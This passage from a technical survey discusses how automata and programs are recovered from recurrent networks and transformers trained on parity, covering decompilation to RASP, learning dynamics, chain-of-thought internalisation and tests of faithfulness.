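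### Whether there are states to extract

The argument against states is stronger for the BERT-type transformers that Zhang, Wei and Sun used than for causal ones. Every position in a BERT-type transformer attends to the whole string, so adding a symbol can change the vectors at all earlier positions, whereas in a causal transformer those vectors stay fixed.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a recurrent network can compute causal self-attention exactly by keeping running totals. The paper then approximates that network with a weighted automaton, in which transitions carry numbers instead of being either present or absent. So a causal transformer does have something that changes step by step, whether stored vectors or running totals. But these need not fall into a small number of classes, and they are not the vector just before the output layer that Adriaensen and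 Maene divide up.

Adriaensen and Maene do not require that vector to have transitions, because they view a transformer as imitating the extended function δ̂, which maps a whole string to its final state. L* requires even less, because its states are classes of prefixes that lead to the same answers whatever string follows. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same string has such classes, though there may be infinitely many. An extracted automaton therefore describes which strings the network treats alike, whether or not an internal vector represents each state.

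In the first version of their paper, Adriaensen and Maene looked for such vectors in the final layer. For each state of an extracted machine, they took a short string that leads to it and added suffixes that return the machine to the same state. For parity, these are the strings with an even number of ones. If the network represents the state by a direction, the vectors for all the extended strings should point roughly the same way. This test is stricter than checking the network's answers, because vectors can lie on the correct side of a boundary and still point in many directions.

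The networks that generalised well mostly passed. In the one trained to recognise strings of ones, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for a state and their mean was 0.960 for one state and 0.990 for the other, where 1 means identical directions. Even this network failed on a single 0 followed by a long run of ones. It misclassified the input as a string of ones from position 54 onwards, because the 0 by then had too little effect on the attention average. Random test strings almost never contain such a run, so the network still had a perfect score at length 1000, and the extraction returned the correct automaton.

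For the two languages that depend on length, the vectors shared a direction only at the lengths used in training, and for parity they did not share one at any length. The output layer favours "even" along one direction and "odd" along the opposite one. As the strings got longer, the vectors became almost perpendicular to both, by which point the network no longer distinguished the two states.

Adriaensen and Maene suggest that one-layer transformers generalise well when a few symbols determine the state. In some automata, a short string leads to the same state from anywhere, so the network can ignore what came before it. In others, the state depends only on the first symbol, or a particular symbol determines it wherever that symbol occurs. The attention heads were consistent with this explanation. For example, in the network for strings that start with a 1, one head attended almost entirely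 to the first symbol. Parity has no such symbols, because a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it, so no string leads to the same state from both starting states.

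## Recovering a program from the weights

L* works only from a network's answers, so it does not reveal how the network computes them. Some researchers therefore start from the weights and try to rewrite the whole network as a short program. This has worked for small transformers trained to sort, copy or find the most frequent symbol, but not for a transformer trained on parity.

### A programming language for transformers

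RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a small language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in 2021. Every variable in a RASP program holds one value per position. A select operation determines which positions each position reads from, and an aggregate operation averages a variable over those positions. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head. Element-wise operations apply the same function at every position, as an MLP does.

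Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a dialect called D-RASP, which weights positions with a softmax as real transformers do. In slightly simplified notation, this D-RASP program decides whether a string has more ones or more zeros:

```
h = aggregate(all positions, token)
logits = project(h, same symbol)
prediction = softmax(logits)
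```

The first line computes the share of each symbol among the tokens so far. With a start marker and a separator around it, the input 1011 makes six tokens, so at the separator h contains 3/6 for the symbol 1 and 1/6 for the symbol 0. The second line uses these shares as the logits and ignores the two markers, so the answer is 1.

A program for parity could begin with the same line. Dividing the share of ones by the share of the start marker gives the number of ones, (3/6)/(1/6) = 3. The parity is the remainder when this number is divided by 2. D-RASP allows any function as an element-wise operation, so this program would be about one line longer than the majority program. But its function has to switch between 0 and 1 with each additional one, while the majority program only compares two numbers. The number of lines therefore does not fully measure how simple a program is.

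### From weights to a program

Huang and colleagues begin with an exact translation. The program starts with two variables that record the token and the position as one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the entry for the actual symbol or position and 0 everywhere else. The transformer multiplies these by its embedding matrices E and P and adds the results. Queries and keys therefore each contain a token part and a position part, and an attention score is the sum of four terms. The term for two tokens uses the matrix

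EᵀQᵀKE,

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. This matrix has one row and one column per symbol, however long the network's own vectors are, and each entry gives the strength with which one symbol attends to another.

Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. A network with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, and each head needs a separate select operation for every pair of variables. A four-layer network of this kind becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

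The translation is exact only if layer normalisation is linear. It normally is not, because it divides each vector by a number that depends on the vector. Huang and colleagues replace that number with a learned constant and check whether this changes the network's predictions. Parity networks may be especially likely to fail this check. Hahn and Rofin proved that parity on long strings requires large weights or strong amplification by normalisation, and a constant cannot reproduce amplification that varies a lot from string to string. However, Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network gets every answer right without normalisation, so the problem is not inherent in parity.

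The next step is to shorten the program. The researchers put a trainable gate on each connection between components, and a closed gate replaces the information passing through it with a constant. They train the gates to minimise

D + λ · (number of open connections),

where D measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original ones. A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program. The pruning starts with connections between whole heads and MLPs, and moves on to single paths and single select operations only within what is left. The millions of lines therefore never have to be written out.

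Finally, the researchers try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple primitives, such as "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the output projections and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs.

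### Which networks yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs, and sometimes others for comparison. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs of up to 150 tokens. For tasks with several outputs, all of them had to match.

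| Tasks | Number | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, accurate on longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, not accurate on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, accurate on longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, not accurate on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |

One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The researchers decompiled a one-layer network, whose full translation has 56 lines, and the four-layer network, whose full translation has 16,201,616. For both, the result was essentially the three-line program above.

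Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. Earlier support came mostly from comparing tasks, as transformers tended to generalise on those with short programs. The decompiled programs also show that some of these transformers do compute their answers by running such a program.

Generalisation and successful decompilation do not always occur together. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks per task from different random starting points. On a task that interleaves three majority problems, they could decompile two networks, although none of the ten reached 90 per cent accuracy at lengths 101 to 150. On one of the copying tasks, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

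### Parity among the failures

Program recovery failed on three algorithmic tasks: parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The best parity network had four layers and vectors of 256 entries. It answered correctly on 93.9 per cent of strings within the training lengths, 67.5 per cent at lengths 51 to 100 and 63.2 per cent at lengths 101 to 150. No version with linear normalisation gave the same answer as this network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

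This network had not fully learned parity even at the training lengths, so its failure is weaker evidence than the failure of a network that got every short string right. Its scores are consistent with a counter that works only up to a limit. The researchers sampled strings so that, at each length, every number of ones was equally likely. With that sampling, a network that was right on strings with up to 28 ones and guessed on all others would score about 94, 70 and 62 per cent in the three length ranges. Other methods could produce similar scores, so the scores do not establish that the network counts.

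The three formal languages on which the networks lost accuracy at longer lengths also involve remainders. One consists of strings with an even length and an even number of ones, so it includes the parity condition. Another requires the difference between the numbers of zeros and ones to be divisible by three. The third excludes strings in which an odd-length run of ones is followed by an odd-length run of zeros.

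One language with a parity condition did yield a program. The language contains all even-length strings of the letter a, so recognizing it is equivalent to computing parity on strings of ones. A one-layer network made no errors at any tested length, and the program recovered from it has five lines. The program compares the current position with that of the start marker and allows the string to end after every second letter. It does not need to count, because the learned position vectors distinguish odd positions from even ones. Using position this way would not work for parity in general, because a 0 advances the position without adding to the number of ones.

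This program also shows how parity can make decompilation harder. Huang and colleagues try to write each MLP as a sum of one-input functions, which are easier to interpret. They could not do so here because the string may end if the start marker and the current position are both odd or both even. This is an XOR condition, which a sum of one-input functions cannot express for the same reason that a linear function cannot compute XOR. The researchers instead kept the MLP whole and interpreted it by inspecting its outputs. A network that merged the parities of adjacent blocks would present the same problem at every merge.

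### What a counting dialect predicts

Theoretical work on length generalisation mostly uses another dialect, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can test the symbol at a position, count the positions so far that meet a condition, and check whether a weighted sum of such counts is at least zero. It can also combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". C-RASP has no operation for taking remainders.

Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP defines the same functions as a restricted form of D-RASP. The restricted programs round their results to a fixed number of bits, use only logarithms of rational numbers as parameters, and do not use positions. The rounding rules out the parity program sketched earlier, which needs more precision for longer strings.

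No C-RASP program computes parity at every length. The proof uses a string of only ones, where the test for the symbol 1 is true at every position. If a condition eventually stops changing, its count then either stays fixed or rises by one at each position. A weighted sum of such counts eventually has the form ai + b at position i, so its sign stops changing too. Every condition in the program therefore eventually stops changing, but the parity alternates at every position.

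Positional information would solve the problem for this particular string, as it did for the strings of a's. But if that information repeats every p positions, the problem returns for a string in which p − 1 zeros follow each 1. All the ones then have the same positional information, and the argument applies again to each place within the repeating block.

C-RASP can express parity for strings of limited length by listing the odd counts of 1s, such as exactly one, three, or five. Such a program gets longer as the maximum length increases, and it gives wrong answers beyond the last count on its list. The 1986 network by Rumelhart and colleagues, which has one neuron for each count, works the same way.

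Together with the conjecture, this suggests that a transformer trained on short strings will not learn to compute parity on much longer ones. The experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues are consistent with this. The four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues does not contradict the argument, because it uses numbers that grow with the length of the string. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, while the conjecture is about what training finds.

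### A parity program from a recurrent network

Researchers can recover a program for parity from a recurrent network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this process in *Opening the AI black box*.

1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that reaches perfect test accuracy on the task.
2. Simplify its weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden vector, which leaves the network's answers unchanged.
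3. Group the hidden vectors into clusters and label each cluster with bits or integers.
4. Tabulate how each input symbol moves the network from one label to another, find a short formula for the table, and insert it into a Python loop.

The smallest network for the parity of all bits so far had a hidden vector of one number and no layer wider than two neurons. The recovered program updates its state with `next_a = a ^ b`, where `a` is the previous state, `b` is the new bit and `^` is Python's symbol for XOR. This is the transition function of the two-state automaton.

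The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Several of the tasks resemble parity.

| Task | Program recovered |
|---|---|
| XOR of two strings, bit by bit | yes |
| Parity of all bits so far | yes |
| Parity of the number of zeros so far | yes |
| Parity of the last two or three bits | yes |
| Parity of the last four bits | no |
| Number of bits so far, modulo 2 | no |
| Running sum modulo 3 | yes |
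| Running sum modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 | no |

The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so each "no" means the extraction failed. One striking failure is the number of bits modulo 2, which needs only two states, just like parity. Michaud and colleagues name two common causes of failure but do not assign one to every task. Noise in the hidden vectors can put wrong entries into the table, and then no short formula fits it. Some networks store information in continuous quantities that do not form clusters.

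The labelling step may be another obstacle, because the method tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two clusters allow 2 assignments. The program for the last three bits stores all three, which takes eight clusters and allows 40,320 assignments. Storing four bits would take sixteen clusters, with about 21 trillion assignments.

A recovered program is useful because people can prove things about it. Michaud and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that another recovered program correctly adds any two ten-bit numbers. The proof applies to the network only on inputs where the network and the program agree.

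A program is easier to recover from a recurrent network than from a transformer that answers in one pass. The recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so recovering that update gives the whole algorithm, while the transformer may do something different in each layer.

### Transformers built to be read

Another approach changes the transformer before training. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer in which every entry of the residual stream is a separate variable. Each attention head copies a value from one position, and each small MLP usually reads just two variables. These choices start as weighted mixtures and gradually become hard selections during training. Afterwards, the researchers identify which position each head copies from and fit a formula to each MLP.

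For the parity of the last two bits, the recovered code simplifies to

y = x + x′ − 2xx′,

where x and x′ are the current and the previous bit. This is XOR written with ordinary arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues note that tasks in which a state has to pass along the sequence may need more layers for longer inputs, so the design does not remove the usual limit on answering in a single pass.

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote transformer weights directly, without training, for 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication. All the networks were fully accurate on new examples. A fresh session of the same model could rebuild an equally accurate network for each task from a description of at most 200 words.

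Agents can also translate such weights back into code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol translated a network that another AI model had written for the video game Breakout into Python, without running the network. The code matched the network in every game state. Only 4 per cent of that network's weights had been set, compared with nearly all the weights in a network trained on the same game. Much of the difficulty of reading weights therefore seems to come from how training spreads a computation across them.

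### Two readings of a failed decompilation

When Huang and colleagues cannot decompile a transformer that does badly on longer inputs, they attribute the failure to the transformer, which may rely on heuristics and so contain no short program to recover. In support of this, removing more than a few connections changed the answers of most of these networks, even when the researchers left normalisation unchanged.

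The method could also fail because networks behave erratically on long inputs. The researchers tested this on six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor beyond them. When a program only had to match the network on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three networks passed the first stage of simplification and three still failed. So some networks' computations seem to be hard to simplify even on inputs where they give the right answers. The parity network was left out of this test because it was not accurate enough at the training lengths.

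In other cases, the method probably missed an algorithm that was there. It failed on the network for brackets nested up to three deep, even though that network made no errors at any length. The method recovered similar programs for depths of two, four and twelve, and the same approach would work for three. An even clearer example is a network that was still learning to copy strings without repeated symbols. Shortly before the end of training, it copied 81 per cent of strings of 101 to 150 tokens without error. It could hardly have done this without most of the copying algorithm, but decompilation succeeded only on the finished network.

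According to the C-RASP argument, training on short strings of parity is unlikely to produce a short program that works at every length. A network could still contain a method that works for limited lengths, such as counting the ones and looking up the answer. Decompilation would miss that method if it depended on normalisation, or if the network became erratic on longer strings. Huang and colleagues' result does not distinguish between these possibilities. A better test would use a transformer that makes no errors at its training lengths, like the best networks of Liu and colleagues, and require the program to match the transformer only at those lengths.

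## How the automaton forms during training

Most methods for recovering automata and programs start from a fully trained network. Van Rossem and Saxe instead extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data, to see how a recurrent network learns the parity automaton. Their method does not transfer directly to transformers. Most of the theory on transformers concerns which training signals let them learn parity at all.

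### States that merge in a recurrent network

In the streaming parity task, a network computes the parity of a bit string of any length. The network had one recurrent layer of 100 neurons and was trained on all strings of up to 10 bits, about 2,000 in total. Because this set included every prefix of each string, the network had to give the correct parity after each bit. After training, it gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

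Each distinct hidden vector counts as a state. Computed vectors are rarely equal, so Van Rossem and Saxe treated two vectors as the same if their distance was below 1 per cent of the standard deviation of all the vectors. The network's updates determine the transitions. For example, reading a 1 moves the automaton from the state for 01 to the state for 011.

At the start of training, when the weights were small and random, the automaton had only a few states, and their outputs were arbitrary. During training it grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. This tree gives the right answers for strings of up to 10 bits but has no states for longer strings. States began to merge at about the time the training loss reached zero. Once enough of them had merged, every transition led to an existing state, and the error on longer strings dropped suddenly at all tested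 lengths.

The final automaton still had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm, which merges states that give the same answers for all further input, reduced it to the two-state parity machine. Merging these states doesn't change the automaton's answers, so the larger automaton was also correct for every string. The network could in principle diverge from the automaton, because the extraction ignores small differences between vectors, but tests on very long strings showed no divergence.

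### Why the states merge

Suppose the network answers correctly for 11 but not for 101, although both strings contain an even number of 1s. If training moves the vector for 101 towards the vector for 11, the output for 101 also moves towards the right answer, because the output changes continuously with the vector. Gradient descent therefore tends to pull together nearby vectors that need the same outputs.

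Van Rossem and Saxe turn this idea into a model of two nearby vectors. Let d be their squared distance at the start, and let N be the number of continuations that follow both strings in the training data. The model predicts a final squared distance of

D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²), with A = d − cNs/d,

where s is the average squared difference between the outputs that the two vectors initially lead to, and c compares the learning speeds of the vectors and of the output function. B² is cN times the average squared difference between the correct outputs. The vectors merge, with D = 0, only if B is zero and A is negative.

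B is zero if the correct output is the same for both strings after every continuation. For parity, this means that both have even parity or both have odd parity. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged met this condition.

The condition on A depends on the training set-up. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that A is negative when

N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ > C,

where G is the factor by which the initial network shrinks distances at each step, m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant. Merging therefore requires enough data, small initial weights and long enough strings. Longer strings have fewer continuations in the training set, but if G is below one half, G⁻ᵐ grows faster than N shrinks. In the experiment, pairs began to merge only above a certain length, which helps explain why the final automaton had redundant states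 for short strings.

Because the constant is unknown, the theory cannot predict where merging begins, but it does predict a sharp boundary. Van Rossem and Saxe tested this by varying the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights. All the networks fitted their training data, but accuracy on 100-bit strings jumped from 50 to 100 per cent only once the training set was large enough and the initial weights small enough. A network can therefore score perfectly on the training strings with either a tree that stops at their length or an automaton that works at any length.

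The network builds a tree before collapsing it. The proposed explanation is that vectors for longer strings move faster during training, because the network applies the same weights more often to produce them. If two vectors move in the same direction at different speeds, they first move apart. As expected, pairs of strings with very different lengths were more likely to separate before merging. The average distance between all vectors kept growing throughout training, so the merging was not just an overall shrinking of distances.

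Randomly generated automata with up to seven states gave similar results. The theory leaves out noise, regularisation and interactions between distant vectors. It also treats the two vectors as free to move, even though the same weights produce both.

### What carries over to transformers

Van Rossem and Saxe tested one-layer transformers on addition and subtraction modulo a fixed number, not on parity. They found no clear merging among the hidden vectors, but the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent network. This number depended heavily on the distance threshold for treating two patterns as the same. Throughout training, the method found a single state if the threshold was much larger, and a separate state for every input if it was much smaller.

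The continuity argument should also apply to transformers, since their outputs change smoothly with their activations. When two vectors merge in a recurrent network, every later update affects them in the same way, which is how a finite automaton can arise from a tree. But a transformer that answers in one pass has no such update, and its later positions can still attend to the two different prefixes.

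Written steps already group the prefixes by parity, since every prefix with an even number of 1s leads to the token 0 and every prefix with an odd number leads to the token 1. If the network relies on that token, it no longer has to learn which prefixes belong together. It must still learn to find the next bit, which the iteration head does, and to combine that bit with the state, which the MLP after it does.

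### Lookup and transition develop together

*Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for how these two abilities develop. The task is to track one object as it moves among 32 places. Each sequence lists ten moves, chosen from 32 random permutations, then the object's starting place and its place after each move. Parity would be the same task with two places and two moves, "stay" and "swap".

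The next move is always ten tokens back, so attention only has to learn a fixed distance. The network replaces the ordinary MLP with one 32 × 32 matrix for each move. It sums these matrices, weighted by the attention on each move, and applies the result to the current place. If training succeeds, each matrix acts like the permutation it represents.

Three averages describe the network's progress. A is the share of attention on the right move, R is the overlap between each matrix and its own permutation, and S is the overlap with the permutations of other moves. In simplified form, the equations are

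dR/dt = E · (A + (1 − A)/32)

dS/dt = E · (1 − A)/32

dA/dt = c · E · A(1 − A)(R − S),

where E is the probability the network gives to wrong places, t is rescaled training time, and c is a constant.

At the start, the network spreads its attention evenly over the ten moves, so A is 0.1, while R and S are zero. R then grows at a rate of 0.128E and S at 0.028E. Each matrix learns a mixture of all the permutations, because attention does not yet single out the move that caused each change. Attention hardly improves until R is noticeably larger than S. After that, better attention makes the matrices more accurate, which improves attention further. Once A is close to 1, R grows almost eight times as fast as at the start for the same E, and S stops growing.

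Averages over 100 simulated training runs closely matched these equations. The network first learned a rough mixture, then the lookup, and finally the accurate transitions. This order may not hold for ordinary transformers, because Forner and colleagues fixed the embeddings and built the matrix module for this task. Li and colleagues found that networks that answer directly can go through other stages, such as learning the parity of a permutation before the permutation itself.

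The equations also help explain why the final answer can improve so abruptly. If the network gets a single step right with probability ρ, then after L steps with N possible states the final accuracy is approximately

(N − 1)/N · ((Nρ − 1)/(N − 1))ᴸ + 1/N.

The formula allows for a later error that restores the right state. For parity it becomes ½ + ½(2ρ − 1)ᴸ, because any two errors cancel. The table below shows the result for ten steps.

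| Accuracy of one step | Final accuracy, 32 states | Final accuracy, parity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 90% | 36% | 55% |
| 99% | 90% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

The accuracy of the final parity is predicted to improve little while the accuracy of each step rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and then to improve rapidly. In the simulations, the final accuracy rose sharply, but slightly later than predicted because the spread of the network's logits increased during training.

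### Why the final answer alone teaches so little

In sparse parity, the network must also discover which bits count. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain why this is hard when the training data contain only the final answer. They write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one, so that the parity y is the product of the relevant bits. For a network with output f(x) and a squared-error loss, the gradient is

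−2 · E[y ∇f(x)] + 2 · E[f(x) ∇f(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the first term depends on which bits are relevant.

The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of ∇f with all parities therefore add up to no more than the average squared size of ∇f. With 16 relevant bits out of 30, that total is spread over 145,422,675 candidate subsets. The part of the gradient that identifies the right subset is then typically at least 12,000 times smaller than ∇f, and slight inaccuracies can hide it.

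Wies and colleagues proved a hardness result for unlimited training data, and Kim and Suzuki extend it to finite samples. They assume that the number of relevant bits is proportional to the string's length and that the learner has access only to slightly inaccurate gradients of the average loss. With a polynomial number of such gradients, the learner does essentially no better than a network that always outputs 0, which is halfway between the two possible answers.

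This theorem lets an adversary choose the inaccuracies, so its conditions are harsher than those of ordinary training. It also doesn't cover every way of learning. Gaussian elimination, for example, can find the relevant bits from a number of examples proportional to the length of the string, because it compares individual examples instead of averaging over them. The data therefore contain enough information to find the bits, but the average gradient contains very little of it.

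The theorem does not cover full parity, which has only one candidate subset. The obstacle to learning full parity is the sensitivity that Hahn and Rofin studied. The theorem also does not cover sparse parity with a small, fixed number of relevant bits, which gradient descent can learn, sometimes after a long delay.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, examined such delays, known as grokking, on several tasks. One was sparse parity with three relevant bits out of 40, which gives 9,880 possible sets of relevant bits. They studied the final linear layer separately from the rest of the network. To measure how well the earlier layers had organised their activations, they projected the activations onto random subspaces and recorded the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary could separate the labels at least half the time.

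Across the tasks, the activations improved gradually while accuracy on new inputs stayed low. The final layer adapted faster than the activations and fitted the training examples before the activations supported a general solution. A sudden rise in accuracy on new inputs can therefore follow a long period of steady improvement inside the network. In Forner and colleagues' model, the sudden rise similarly follows gradual improvement in single steps.

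### Learning two bits at a time

Writing out intermediate results removes most of the search. Kim and Suzuki assume that the number of relevant bits, k, is a power of two, and arrange the computation as a binary tree. The first written steps give the parities of pairs of relevant bits, the next steps combine those results in pairs, and the last step gives the answer. The tree has k − 1 steps, each with only two inputs.

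The transformer has one layer and one attention head. Attention depends only on positions, and a fixed function φ replaces the MLP. If the head gives half its weight to each of two values a and b, each +1 or −1, it outputs (a + b)/2. This average is 0 if the values differ and +1 or −1 if they agree. The function φ maps 0 to −1 and both +1 and −1 to +1, so the result is ab, the parity of the two. The network only has to learn which two positions to attend to at each step.

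These positions can be found from the gradient because every step has its own target. At the start, attention is uniform, so z is the average of many random bits and is close to 0, where φ(z) is approximately −1 + cz². Squaring the average produces the product of every pair of bits. Only one of these products matches the target, so the gradient increases attention to the two positions in that pair, while the gradient at the other positions is little more than sampling noise. For the first steps in a 30-bit string, there are 435 pairs. The useful signal shrinks in proportion to 1/n² as the length n grows, according to *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, which uses the same φ in a deeper network.

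Kim and Suzuki prove that their transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if it is given the correct results of earlier steps during training, a practice called teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, the model must use its own intermediate results, which are useless at first. It can still learn in a logarithmic number of updates if additional data are used to check those results and a filter blocks any step whose inputs are uninformative.

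Wen and colleagues' networks gained this benefit without a tree, learning sparse parity by writing the running parity instead. In both cases the training data include the intermediate results, which are much of what a learner without written steps would have to discover.

A trained network can also generate written steps for longer problems itself. Huang and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that follows an object through permutations, which did not generalise far enough directly. They prove that after training on its own solutions to problems of one length, the network can solve problems twice as long, and can then repeat the process.

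### Moving the steps into the layers

Internalisation is the gradual removal of written steps during training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves that it works for a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is the number of relevant bits. Each stage of training hides one level of the tree, and each layer learns one level, so 16 relevant bits require four layers and four stages.

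In the experiment with 30 bits, 15 extra positions held the written results: eight on the first level, then four, two and one. Writing them out would take 15 sequential runs through the network. After internalisation, the same positions contained only padding, and the network used them as working space in a single run. An automaton that read one relevant bit per layer would have needed about 16 layers instead of four.

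The attention maps showed pairwise merging, which the design strongly encouraged. Fixed gates let each layer write only at the positions for its own level, and a mask kept positions from attending to their own level or higher ones. The written steps determined how to group the bits. The network learned which positions to read, but the researchers had specified the order of the merges.

In the proof, the gates keep the nearly constant outputs of untrained layers from masking the signal in later layers. Before a layer has learned where to attend, it averages many random bits and gets a value near 0, which φ turns into −1 almost everywhere. The proof also rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after each stage, which keeps the trained layers unchanged while the next one learns. It requires slightly more than n² fresh examples per stage and assumes that k grows in proportion to n.

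*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single layer can also be enough. The written steps are the running parities of the relevant bits, and training removes them one at a time, starting with the first. If the relevant positions are 2, 5 and 9, the network first learns to output bit 2 directly after the input, then the parity of bits 2 and 5, and finally the parity of all three. At each stage it already has the attention weights for the previous answer and must find one more bit.

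The final output has the form

σ(Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ),

where xⱼ is the bit at position j and wⱼ is its attention weight. The fixed function σ is 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones, with straight lines in between. In effect, the network adds up the relevant bits and takes the remainder modulo 2. It began by writing the automaton's states and ended with the counting solution.

| | Log₂ k layers | One layer |
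|---|---|---|
| Written steps at the start | tree of merges | running parity |
| Removal of steps | one level of the tree at a time | one step at a time |
| Stages of training | log₂ k | k |
| Work done by the fixed function | parity of two bits | parity of any count |
| Method at the end | pairwise merging | counting |

The number of layers therefore depends on what the fixed function can do. One layer is enough for the one-layer network because σ already gives the right parity for every possible count. Tsilivis and colleagues show that with on the order of d³ examples per stage, up to a logarithmic factor, the trained network is correct on every d-bit string with high probability. Both theorems are about finding the relevant bits, and neither shows that an MLP would learn the parity function itself.

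### Ordinary transformers without their written steps

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested transformers with trainable MLPs on addition modulo n (parity when n = 2) and on permutations of three objects. In the main experiments, four-layer networks had to give the state after 15, 20 or 25 steps. Networks trained only on the final state failed, while those that wrote out every state succeeded. Gradually removing the written states often produced networks that answered new random inputs directly. Liu and colleagues had trained transformers that learned parity without writing out states, but their training normally supplied the correct state at every position.

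Some single-layer networks also succeeded, so internalisation does not require one layer for each hidden step. Among networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers and about the same number of parameters, the wider, shallower ones succeeded more often at addition modulo 7 over 25 steps. This suggests that the hidden computation uses the network's width more than its depth.

Networks failed more often for moduli 11 and 13 than for 14, 15 and 16. One possible reason is that a network can split addition modulo some composite numbers into smaller problems. For example, the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 7 together determine the remainder modulo 14, and a construction that uses this needs an MLP width proportional to 2 + 7 instead of 14. However, this does not explain the result for 16, which the construction cannot split.

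Removing the steps in stages may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on a single mixture of examples with different numbers of written steps, where each example included a hint giving the length of the expected answer. Some of these networks learned to either answer directly or write all the steps, depending on the hint.

Internalisation often made the networks less reliable when the researchers tested them on sequences with unusually high or low sums. Networks that wrote every state remained accurate on these sequences, but in example runs with moduli 3 and 4, accuracy fell as training removed more steps. These networks do not meet the strict definition of internalisation used by Tsilivis and colleagues, which requires the same answer as the original network on every input.

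For parity, such a test changes the number of ones. Liu and colleagues had found the same weakness in their transformers and suspected that counting was the cause. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the MLP has to compute a remainder from more than two inputs at once and does not learn this reliably from uniformly random sequences.

Adding layers improved accuracy on unusual inputs for parity, but not for addition modulo 3 or 5. A deeper network could combine fewer bits at a time, as in pairwise merging, and would then depend less on which totals were common in training. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, but they do not show which method the deeper networks used.

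## Testing whether a recovered automaton is the one the network uses

An automaton can match a network's answers without describing how the network computes them. The claim that a network "uses" a recovered automaton can mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. The automaton predicts the network's outputs.
2. A simple probe can read the automaton's states from the network's activations.
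3. Changing the encoded state changes later outputs as the transition function predicts.
4. The account also holds on longer and more unusual inputs.

### Where each claim can fail

A network can give the same answers as an automaton without representing the automaton's state after every bit. For example, a network that answers only at the end of an 8-bit string could compute the parity of bits 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. The two-state automaton predicts every answer, but the network never computes the automaton's state after bit 3, which is the parity of the first three bits. A linear probe cannot recover that state from bit 3 and the parity of bits 1–2, because it would have to compute their XOR.

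A readable state may also have no effect on later answers. If a single-pass transformer gives the parity after every bit, its last layer has to separate "even" from "odd", so a linear probe reads the state perfectly. But no later position reads the last layer. On 10110, the correct answers are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. If an experimenter changes the state encoded in the last layer after the third bit from "even" to "odd", the automaton predicts that the last two answers will change to 0, 0, but in the transformer only the third answer changes.

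Finally, an intervention can work on ordinary inputs and fail on rare ones. Suppose a recurrent network's state is a single number that starts at 1. Each 1 in the input multiplies the state by −1/2, and the sign gives the parity. Flipping the sign by hand flips all later answers, as it should. But in half precision, a 16-bit number format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴, so the 25th 1 rounds the state to zero and the parity is lost. Only about one in 6,000 random 30-bit strings contains at least 25 1s, so a test on 1,000 such strings would miss the problem about 85 per cent of the time.

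### Tests that use only outputs

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents two tests for models that predict the next symbol. The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which also underlies L*, and apply where an automaton determines which symbols are legal.

- Sequence compression takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Any difference is an error.
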